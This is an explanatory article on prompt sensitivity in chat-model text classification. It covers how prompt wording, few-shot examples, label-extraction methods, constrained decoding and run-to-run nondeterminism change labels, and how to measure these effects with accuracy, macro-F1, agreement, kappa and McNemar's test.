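# How prompt wording and few-shot examples change a chat model's answers on classification tasks

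## Classifying text by asking a chat model

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into predefined categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews or safe and unsafe for social media posts. The list of categories is the label set, and every text must receive one label from it. Researchers used to train a separate program for each task, often on thousands of labelled texts. Many now describe the task in ordinary language to a chat model, a language model that its developers have further trained to follow instructions in conversation (also called an "instruction-tuned model" in papers). The model receives the instruction and the text, and its reply contains the label.

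This is convenient, but the label then depends on the wording of the prompt as well as the text, whereas a conventional classifier receives only the text. If the researcher rewords the question, renames the categories or adds an example, the model may label some of the same texts differently. Researchers usually call this prompt sensitivity, and they disagree about how much of it there is and what causes it.

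### From prompt to label

The prompt is everything the model receives. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and from these the model computes a long list of numbers, **h**, that represents patterns in the input. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, liken what happens next to a logistic regression with a very large number of possible outcomes. Each token *t*ᵢ in the model's vocabulary has its own learned weights **w**ᵢ, and the probability that it comes next is

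$$P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. The prompt enters only through **h**, and that is enough for wording to matter: a different wording gives a different **h**, and so different probabilities, even where a human reader would take the two wordings to mean the same.

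Suppose that after some prompt the token "positive" has probability 0.55 and "negative" 0.40, with all other tokens sharing the remaining 0.05 (the numbers are invented). The program running the model picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The reply may be the bare word "positive" or a sentence containing it. The researcher's code then has to turn the reply into a label, and there is more than one way to do this. If a rewording moves the two probabilities to 0.47 and 0.48, the most probable label changes to "negative". A text for which "positive" started at 0.98 would need a much larger shift, so wording should matter most for borderline texts. Fang and colleagues point out that the model produces the most likely continuation, which may not be the correct label.

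### One review, three prompts

Take an invented film review, "The plot is thin, but I would watch it again", and the label set positive and negative. The review contains a complaint and an endorsement, and there is no "mixed" category to put it in. The shortest prompt is a bare completion cue, which sets out the text and leaves a gap:

```
Review: The plot is thin, but I would watch it again
Sentiment:
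```

Nothing here names the two permitted labels, or even makes it plain that the task is classification. "Mixed" would be a sensible continuation, and so would "3 out of 5". A full instruction closes off most of those possibilities:

```
Decide whether the film review below is positive or negative.
A review is positive if the writer would recommend the film or
see it again. Otherwise it is negative.

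Review: The plot is thin, but I would watch it again

Answer with one word: positive or negative.
```

This is a zero-shot prompt, since it contains no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt adds some:

```
Decide whether each film review is positive or negative.

Review: Warm, funny and beautifully acted
Label: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back
Label: negative

Review: The plot is thin, but I would watch it again
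Label:
```

The labelled examples (also called "demonstrations" or "exemplars" in papers) change what the model computes for the last review without changing its weights. This effect is called in-context learning, although the model retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

A researcher can alter each part of such a prompt separately:

| Part of the prompt | In the running example | A possible change |
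|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | "Decide whether the film review below is positive or negative" | "Judge the sentiment of this review" |
| Category definitions | Positive means the writer would recommend the film or see it again | Leave the definition out, or define positive as praise for the film's craft |
| Label words | "positive", "negative" | "good", "bad"; or "A", "B" |
| Sentence form and layout | A command, with the review on its own line | A question; headings; an opening such as "You are a film critic" |
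| Labelled examples | Two short reviews with their labels | Other reviews, another order, or none |
| Output format | One word | A number, or a short reason followed by the label |

Many chat systems split the prompt into a system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, and a user prompt, which contains the specific request. Fang and colleagues advise putting the task and the expected output in the system prompt and the text to classify in the user prompt.

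Category definitions need separate treatment because changing them can change the task. If "positive" means praise for the film's craft, the thin plot counts against labeling the review positive, but if it means willingness to watch the film again, the review is plainly positive. A model that switched its answer between those two definitions would be following its instructions. Prompt sensitivity is a defect only where the task was meant to stay the same, and loose wording can make it hard to tell whether it did.

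### From GPT-3 to chat models

The terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" became standard with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. Brown and colleagues typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into its 2,048-token window. They added an instruction for some tasks and relied on the examples alone for others. In two-way classification, they gave the options meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each as a continuation.

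Examples often helped a great deal. On WebQuestions, which tests factual question answering rather than classification, GPT-3 answered 14.4% of questions correctly with an instruction alone (the zero-shot setting) and 41.5% with examples. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may be unable to tell from an instruction what form the answer should take.

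In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suspected a more specific cause, namely that zero-shot prompts look unlike the text base models train on. To address this, they used instruction tuning. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten templates for each, most of which stated the task as a natural-language instruction, and trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on the resulting examples. They tested it only on kinds of task held out of this training. The tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when they used the template that had done best on separate development data. For classification, they also added the list of permitted answers to the prompt. Without the list, a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", so "yes" itself can be less probable than "no" even when the model favors an affirmative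 answer.

Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already had the form of an unfinished sentence. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, it made performance on unseen tasks worse.

A second kind of training used human judgments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on answers that people had written and then on people's rankings of its outputs. Human raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. Classification made up only 3.5% of the customer prompts in their breakdown by use, so the results are evidence about following instructions in general and provide little evidence about classification in particular. They do show why people no longer needed examples just to get a model to attempt the task.

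The change matters when reading older studies. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that studies of prompt sensitivity in text classification have often reused GPT-3-style prompts. Such prompts may contain no instruction and no list of labels. Suppose a base model's label for the thin-plot review changes when the cue "Sentiment:" becomes "Opinion:". The new cue may have changed how the model weighs the complaint against the endorsement, or only how evident it is that a one-word verdict should follow. The recorded label is the same in both cases, and a large effect of the second kind is weak evidence about a chat model given a full instruction.

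Pecher and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of five models, of 3 to 13 billion parameters, on three text classification datasets and four multiple-choice ones. Switching to the chat version raised average performance by around 1–15% with minimal prompts and 6–21% with full instructions (apparently percentage points). So small models can now gain from instruction tuning, whereas Wei and colleagues found that it made them worse. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models may have been trained on the test data, as Pecher and colleagues acknowledge. Their models are also far smaller than the strongest chat models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about those.

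### Where the labels go

Social scientists use chat models to annotate texts that research assistants would once have read. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, collected 2,143 papers that eight leading journals published between 2022 and late 2025, and found 27 that used a prompted language model to measure a social concept. Those papers contained 50 measurement tasks, 47 of which were annotation. Most of the studies used zero-shot prompts, but the prompts varied in length, in layout, in whether they gave the model a role and in how they tried to restrict its answer. The sample is small, but in most of the papers the main analysis used the model's output, so a change in the labels could change the finding.

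Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often that happens. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the strongest models they tested, they reached a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and with the smaller ones for about half. These figures include errors from the choice of model as well as from the prompt, so they do not isolate the effect of wording.

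In content moderation, the category definitions can be much longer than the rest of the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets the input out as an instruction, then a policy, then the content. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) count 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model built for such prompts, which takes any written policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool to screen generated images and video, but acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, notes that few platforms let such models work independently,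 and gives cost, bias and weaker performance outside English as the reasons.

Developers also use chat models to grade other models' answers, which is a classification task. The test SimpleQA asks short factual questions, and a grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The original grading prompt, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), is few-shot, with a series of worked examples for the grades. *Cortex* (2026) uses a zero-shot prompt for the same three categories, which defines each in one sentence and asks for the letter A, B or C. The two prompts may grade the same answer differently, and even a single prompt can produce inconsistent grades. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) ran the existing grader ten times on each of a sample of answers and found recurring types of answer that received conflicting grades, including numerical answers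 that were only approximately right. It set the randomness of the grader's output very high, which exaggerates the inconsistency but is a good way to find doubtful cases.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

Researchers judge a prompt by comparing the labels it produces with reference labels, usually from human annotators. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the two match. It is easy to understand but can mislead when one category is rare. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 Bluesky posts at random, and their annotators judged 2.7% of them unsafe. A classifier that labeled every post safe would be 97.3% accurate without finding any of the unsafe ones.

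Macro-F1 guards against this by scoring each category separately. For category *i*, precision *P*ᵢ is the share of texts given label *i* that really belong there, and recall *R*ᵢ is the share of texts belonging there that received the label. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the *n* categories:

$$F1_i = \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F1_i$$

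The classifier that labels everything safe has an F1 of about 0.99 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", so its macro-F1 is 0.49. Majumdar and colleagues report that the best model they tried detects unsafe posts with an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the system Bluesky runs.

Two different formulas are called macro-F1. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that some papers average precision and recall over the categories first and then take the harmonic mean, and that the two formulas' results can differ by as much as 0.5. Macro-F1 also depends on how common each category is, because precision does. It is therefore reasonably safe to compare two prompts on the same texts with the same formula, but a gap between the macro-F1 scores of two datasets may only reflect a different mix of categories.

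## How a reply is turned into a label

If a chat model answers the thin-plot review with "I'd call it positive, on balance", a program needs a rule for extracting the label. It can compare the probabilities of the label words before any reply is written, search the reply for a label word, restrict the model to the permitted labels, or have a second model read the label from the reply. These rules do not always give the same label. A new prompt wording can also make the rule fail even when the model's verdict is unchanged, so that a scoring error looks like prompt sensitivity.

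### Comparing the probabilities of the labels

In label-token scoring, the researcher runs the model on the prompt, looks up the probability of each label word as the next token, and picks the most probable label. Every text gets a label, and no reply can be misread because the model doesn't write one. Brown and colleagues used a similar comparison to get GPT-3's answers on two-way classification tasks.

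However, the method uses only the ranking of the labels. Suppose that "positive" has probability 0.61 and "negative" 0.22 under one prompt, but 0.004 and 0.003 under a reworded prompt. The label is "positive" both times, so the two prompts count as agreeing. Under the reworded prompt, though, 0.993 of the probability is on other tokens, such as the "I" of "I'd call it positive", and the two labels' probabilities are so close that a trivial change could reverse their order. The choice of label is then close to arbitrary, but a reader can't tell this from the recorded label.

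Chat models can easily produce probabilities this small. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured the opening tokens of replies to school mathematics problems. The chat version of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995, while the base version spread its probability much more widely. If the most likely token is not a label word, all the labels together get at most the small probability that remains. Telling the model to answer in one word should raise the labels' share, but the scoring method includes no check that it did.

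Two papers compared first-token scoring with written answers on multiple-choice questions. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scoring often gave a different answer from the one the chat model went on to write, and that it was more sensitive to the format of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found the written answers more robust, except for Mistral, the one model whose first tokens matched its written answers. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to supply a fixed opening such as "My answer is" and read the probabilities after it.

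Many researchers cannot use label-token scoring. Companies that host models often return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so some labels may have no probability. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models through online interfaces and got usable token probabilities from none of them.

Labels of several tokens raise a further difficulty. "Very positive" and "very negative" begin with the same token, so the first token cannot separate them. The usual score for a label *y* with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ adds the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities:

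$$s(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

A label can be scored by adding the log probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token can only lower this score, so some researchers divide it by the number of tokens to avoid penalizing long labels. This can change which label is chosen. Suppose "positive" has probability 0.30, while "very" has probability 0.50 and is followed by "positive" with probability 0.56. "Very positive" then has probability 0.28, so "positive" scores higher. Dividing by length is equivalent to comparing 0.30 with the square root of 0.28, about 0.53, which gives "very positive" the higher score.

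Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested both formulas on five classification datasets. For plain-text labels, the choice of formula hardly mattered. For labels inside JSON, a structured data format, the small model Gemma 4 E4B had an average accuracy of 0.696 with the sum and 0.508 with the length-adjusted score, although both formulas used the same saved probabilities. Counting only the tokens at which the permitted labels diverge raised accuracy with the length-adjusted score to 0.713. Counting every token probably lowered accuracy because the remaining tokens of a long label are nearly certain once it has begun, and they inflate its average.

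### Synonyms that split the probability

A model may also assign most of its probability to words for one category but little to the word the researcher chose as that category's label. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even when either would be correct. Suppose that for the thin-plot review "negative" has probability 0.30, "positive" 0.25, "favorable" 0.20 and "good" 0.15. Label-token scoring returns "negative", although 0.60 of the probability is on words that mean positive. The paper proposed reweighting each option by how likely it was in that task to begin with, an early method related to what researchers now call calibration.

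*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) put the size of the problem into a formula. If *L* is the label set and *G*ₗ contains the label *l* and all its synonyms, the competition for a text *x* is

$$\text{SFC}(L,x)=\sum_{l\in L}\bigl(P(G_l\mid x)-P(l\mid x)\bigr)$$

This is hard to compute, because nobody has a full list of synonyms. But synonyms cannot change the chosen label if the total probability outside the label set is smaller than the gap between the top two labels. For example, if the only two labels have probabilities of 0.61 and 0.22, the gap is 0.39 and only 0.17 lies outside the set, so the label is safe. If the probabilities are 0.004 and 0.003, the gap is 0.001 and 0.993 lies outside, so synonyms might change the label.

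Surface form competition was mainly a concern with base models and with prompts that did not name the options. Wei and colleagues addressed it by giving FLAN a list of permitted answers. But according to the 2023 paper, putting more probability on the permitted answers does not always improve accuracy.

### Searching the reply

Generation scoring lets the model write its reply and then extracts a label from it, usually by matching text patterns. Fang and colleagues give the example of a request for a score from 0 to 2, to which a model may reply "two" or "this conversation scores a 2". A program that looks only for a digit misses "two". A search can also match too much, as when a search for "positive" matches "very positive". Cook and Song avoid that by searching for the longest labels first, but their method would still read "not positive" as "positive".

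Fallback rules can do more damage because they turn a failed match into a plausible label. *ABCD* (2026) describes the rule used for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with options A to J. The program looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, and if its patterns fail, it accepts the last standalone capital letter from A to J. The reply "I cannot decide" would therefore count as option I. How often the program needs a fallback depends on the model. In *ABCD*, the main pattern succeeded on over 95% of replies from most models but on only about 70–80% from two DeepSeek models.

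Some replies contain no permitted label. The model may refuse, hedge, or invent a category such as "mixed". Researchers count such replies as errors, leave them out, or assign a label at random, and the choice affects any comparison between prompts. If rewording the prompt changes a correct reply from "positive" to "mostly favorable", counting the new reply as an error lowers accuracy even though the verdict is the same. Leaving it out means the two prompts are scored on different texts.

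When a program cannot extract a label from a reply, the reply may not contain a valid answer. After improving its extraction rules for Korean, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examined 160 replies that its program still could not read and found a valid answer in only two. Checking replies by hand shows whether the model or the rule failed, and it need not take long. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked 100 replies per model and found that its rule had handled at least 98% of them correctly. A study of prompt wording should check a sample from every prompt, since a rule written for one prompt's replies may fail on another's.

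Unreadable replies can be very rare when the labels are short and the model is recent. In Cook and Song's experiments, 0.22% of replies from the smallest Gemma 4 model and 0.01% from the largest were unreadable.

### Output limited to permitted labels

Software can also rule out unreadable replies in advance. In constrained decoding, it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and rescales the rest. If *V* is the set of tokens allowed at that point, an allowed token *t* gets the new probability

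$$P_C(t)=\frac{P(t)}{\sum_{u\in V}P(u)}$$

Researchers often specify what is allowed in a JSON schema, a description of the fields that the reply must contain. A schema for the film reviews might include this field:

```
"sentiment": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["positive", "negative"],
  "description": "Positive if the writer would see the film again"
}
```

Rescaling does not resolve the near-tie described above. The probabilities 0.004 and 0.003 become 0.57 and 0.43, and the reply is now a valid label, "positive". *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that with longer labels, a model can also start a permitted label and then have to continue with tokens that it assigns low probability. In a fact-checking task with the labels "SUPPORTS", "REFUTES" and "NOT ENOUGH INFO", a model about to write "NOT TRUE" can write "NOT", but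 the software then forces it to finish with "ENOUGH INFO", which changes the meaning.

Researchers disagree about whether constraints make answers worse. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that constraints cannot reduce expected accuracy if the prompt and the expected format stay the same and the correct answer remains permitted. This is because the denominator in the formula is at most 1, so the correct answer's probability cannot fall. But the proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. A tolerant search program would accept "Answer: positive", whereas a constraint that forbids the word "Answer" makes the model choose a label where it would have written something else.

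That difference helps explain the losses that Cook and Song found in small models. On a dataset of bank customers' queries with 77 categories, Llama 3.2 1B gave the correct label only when unconstrained for 11.6% of texts, and only when constrained for 1.7%. For Gemma 4 31B, neither figure exceeded 0.05% on any of the five datasets. Averaged over nine models, accuracy was 0.724 for freely written labels, 0.723 for constrained labels and 0.715 for constrained JSON. Replacing the labels with single letters, which makes scoring easier, lowered accuracy more, to 0.671 when the letters were freely written.

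Ibrahim and Zaki ran a similar comparison with a larger commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 18 social science annotation tasks. Moving from free text to a schema that listed the options raised the median macro-F1 on the 15 main tasks from 0.669 to 0.676. Invalid answers fell from 34 to 16, and some remained because the service sometimes fell back to unconstrained text. The largest gain by far, 11.4 points, came on a task with 114 categories of film character. With the schema, the model gave about 12 more correct labels on that task but only seven fewer invalid ones, so better parsing cannot explain the whole gain.

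On this evidence, a schema makes little difference to the average classification accuracy of capable models, but it can still change many individual labels. When Cook and Song constrained Qwen3 14B's JSON replies on a task that sorted film reviews into five levels of sentiment, 7.5% of the labels went from wrong to right and 8.9% from right to wrong. These changes affected about one review in six but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

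Studies of mathematics and reasoning report larger drops in accuracy and disagree about the cause. In *The Format Tax* (2026), accuracy was 61.5% with free replies, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the drop came from asking for the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking barely lowered accuracy, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are a poor guide to annotation, because a format that interferes with working out the answer can do much more harm in a mathematics problem than in a one-word classification.

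### The schema as part of the prompt

The wording of a schema can affect the model's answer, because a field's name comes before its value in the reply and is part of the text from which the model computes that value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed the name of one field from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5% to 48.5%.

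Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, asked models to sort 48 short workplace messages by the order in which they gave a conclusion and a reason. The four categories had made-up names such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model had to rely on the definitions. GPT-5.4 without reasoning classified 27.5% of the messages correctly when given no definitions, 80% when the definitions appeared only in the schema's description, and 91% when they were in the system prompt.

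Lin then left the correct definitions in the system prompt and swapped the ones in the schema. Accuracy fell from 100% to 73% for GPT-5.5 without reasoning, and from 52.5% to 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Random guessing would give 25%, so Haiku must largely have been following the wrong definitions. GPT-4.1 lost only about three points. The order of the fields also mattered. Requiring some written reasoning before the label added 15 to 24 points in the models that had room to improve.

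Most researchers would probably see smaller effects than these, because ordinary label words already have meaning. Lin also notes that on many intuitive tasks the strongest models scored near the maximum wherever the definitions were placed. Still, a researcher who revises a codebook in the prompt but forgets to update the copy in the schema gives the model conflicting instructions, and adding a schema to make parsing easier may also change the prompt.

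### Asking a second model

A second model can interpret replies that match no pattern, such as "I'd watch it again, so the good outweighs the bad". In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the program first applies a series of patterns, then prompts GPT-4o-mini with the question and the reply to return the letter of the chosen option. The program uses the pattern's result only if GPT-4o-mini returns no letter.

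An extracting model identifies the label a reply gives. A judging model also receives the correct answer and checks whether the reply matches it. Judging models work for benchmarks, but they cannot label new texts, which do not yet have a correct answer to compare against. An extracting model that also receives the original question may answer it itself when the reply does not.

A second model used to extract the label also depends on its prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave judging models two equivalent prompts for choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was the same under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on seven. Ten questions is a tiny sample. An extractor should also be steadier than this, because reading off a label is easier than choosing the better response. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark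 for this kind of sensitivity in judging models.

### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring error?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven chat models on six question-answering benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the four open models by the log-likelihood of the options, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge written replies to the same prompts.

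On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model, ranged across templates from 0.25, no better than guessing among four options, to 0.90 under log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28, compared with 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

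The templates help explain why. Some labeled the options with letters and others with numbers, and some asked for a particular sentence, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction starts its reply with "I", so the options may have had tiny probabilities when the program compared them. Comparing values like 0.004 and 0.003 would make accuracy swing widely even if the written answers never changed.

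On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program instead of a judge to recognize equivalent expressions, and its rankings were about as consistent as the judge's. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge. Using a judge also cut the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.141 to 0.018, so the finding is not limited to recent models.

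Scoring can make a model look much more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. But answers can also change between prompts without changing accuracy, because gains and losses can cancel. If a model labels texts 1 to 80 out of 100 correctly with one prompt and texts 11 to 90 correctly with another, its accuracy is 80% both times, but the two prompts differ in correctness on 20 texts.

Hua and colleagues' own human check shows that such changes occurred. Three annotators judged the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions received the same verdict of right or wrong under every template. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions that Gemma-2 answered, only 52% did. The measure is strict, since one differing verdict in 12 breaks the agreement. But it misses switches from one wrong option to another, so the chosen option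 could have stayed the same on fewer than 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions.

These benchmarks also differ from annotation with a fixed label set. They test whether the model knows an answer, whereas the difficulty in annotation often comes from an ambiguous text or a vague category. Short, fixed labels are easier to extract than free answers, so with a competent extraction rule there should be less scoring error to remove. Researchers who use the labels as data also care which texts received each label, because a prompt that moves 50 posts into "unsafe" and a different 50 out of it may leave accuracy unchanged but alter which users appear to be posting unsafe material.

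## Telling a wording effect from chance

A chat model can give the same text different labels when a researcher runs an identical prompt twice. If the labels of 30 texts out of 100 change after the researcher rewords the prompt, some of those labels might have changed anyway. The wording effect is the amount by which disagreement between the two prompts exceeds disagreement between two runs of one prompt.

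### Why one prompt can return two labels

The most obvious cause is the random draw of tokens, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models repeatedly chose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that model's most common verdict on the same question. At temperature 0, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, which may explain some of the remaining variation.

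Rounding can change a label even at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation at temperature 0 to batching. A server processes several users' requests together and adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities a minute later.

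The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Replies have far fewer chances to split this way when the model gives only a one-word label than when it writes a long reply or several paragraphs of reasoning before the label.

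Such small differences change a label only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same inputs one at a time and in batches of 32 (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At each of these, the top token had been at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. The probabilities of 0.47 and 0.48 in the film-review example are that close, while 0.55 and 0.40 are not. With a coarser number format, 320 positions changed. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed nothing.

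*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a similar pattern on several kinds of hardware. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly varied between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably. Chance therefore affects the same borderline texts whose labels a rewording can most easily change, so the two effects are hard to tell apart in individual texts.

Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can remove the noise, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies by using software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. People who use a company's hosted model usually can't control batching and have to measure the noise instead.

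Researchers should measure how much the answers change between identical runs for both the original and the reworded prompt. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching affected inputs of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16, but had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. A reworded prompt usually has a different length, so even if rerunning the original reproduces every answer, rerunning the new one may not.

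### Spread, agreement and repeat agreement

The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the accuracy spread, the gap between the best and worst prompt in a set *S*:

$$\text{spread}=\max_{p\in S}\text{Acc}(p)-\min_{p\in S}\text{Acc}(p)$$

Measuring the spread in accuracy across prompts requires reference labels. The spread can only grow as a researcher tries more prompts, so a spread from five prompts is not comparable to one from fifty. It also does not show changes in individual answers that cancel out, as some did in the human check by Hua and colleagues.

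The agreement rate catches those changes and needs no reference labels. If *y*ᵢ(*p*) is the label that text *i* receives under prompt *p*, then over *N* texts

$$\text{Agr}(p,q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i(p)=y_i(q)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. Repeat agreement is the same quantity for two runs of one prompt. The cost of rewording is repeat agreement minus the agreement rate.

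Suppose that two prompts, A and B, sort 100 texts into two categories with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 65 | 15 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 5 |

Both prompts are 80% accurate, so the accuracy spread is zero. They agree on 70 texts, the 65 that both get right and the 5 that both get wrong. With only two labels, two wrong answers to the same text must match. If repeat agreement is 96%, rewording lowers agreement by 26 points. Sampling error can't plausibly explain so large a gap even with only 100 texts, as the 95% intervals are roughly 60–78% for agreement between the prompts and 90–98% for repeat agreement.

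High agreement can be misleading when one category is rare. If two moderation prompts each call 3% of posts unsafe, they agree on at least 94% of posts even if they flag none in common. Many papers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement Agrₑ that would arise by chance if the two sets of labels had the same frequencies but were otherwise unrelated:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{Agr}-\text{Agr}_e}{1-\text{Agr}_e}$$

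Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If every run in the example gave each label to half the texts, chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa would be 0.40 between the prompts and 0.92 between reruns.

Agreement between repeated runs of the same model varies a good deal. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three models classify German survey answers twice at temperature 0. Mistral NeMo gave identical labels both times, and the intraclass correlation (an agreement measure with a maximum of 1) was 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for Llama 3.2. But in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), kappa between runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro in its reasoning mode was only about 0.77–0.80, at temperatures from 0 to 1.

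*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured how much one judging model's labels changed between reruns and between equivalent prompts. Reruns at temperature 0 agreed on 93–97% of labels, with a kappa of 0.90–0.95. Rewriting the prompt lowered kappa to 0.68 for one set of categories and 0.72 for another, which is a clear wording effect. For the DeepSeek model, a kappa of about 0.70 between two prompts would be mostly noise.

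### McNemar's test

A researcher may also want to know whether one prompt is more accurate than the other. Since both prompts label the same texts, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the texts that exactly one prompt gets right. Let *b* be the number right only under A and *c* the number right only under B. If the prompts are equally accurate, each of these texts is as likely to fall on one side as on the other, and *b* and *c* should be close. The statistic, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives it for comparing prompts, is

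$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example, *b* and *c* are both 15, so the statistic is 0 and there is no evidence that either prompt is more accurate.

If the 30 texts instead split 25 to 5, prompt A is 90% accurate, prompt B is 70% accurate, and the statistic is 20²/30, or 13.3. Equally accurate prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in 10,000. The agreement rate is still 70% and the effect of rewording still 26 points, because both depend on how many answers change, whereas McNemar's test checks whether the changes favor one prompt. With 30 such texts, the split must be at least 21 to 9 to be significant.

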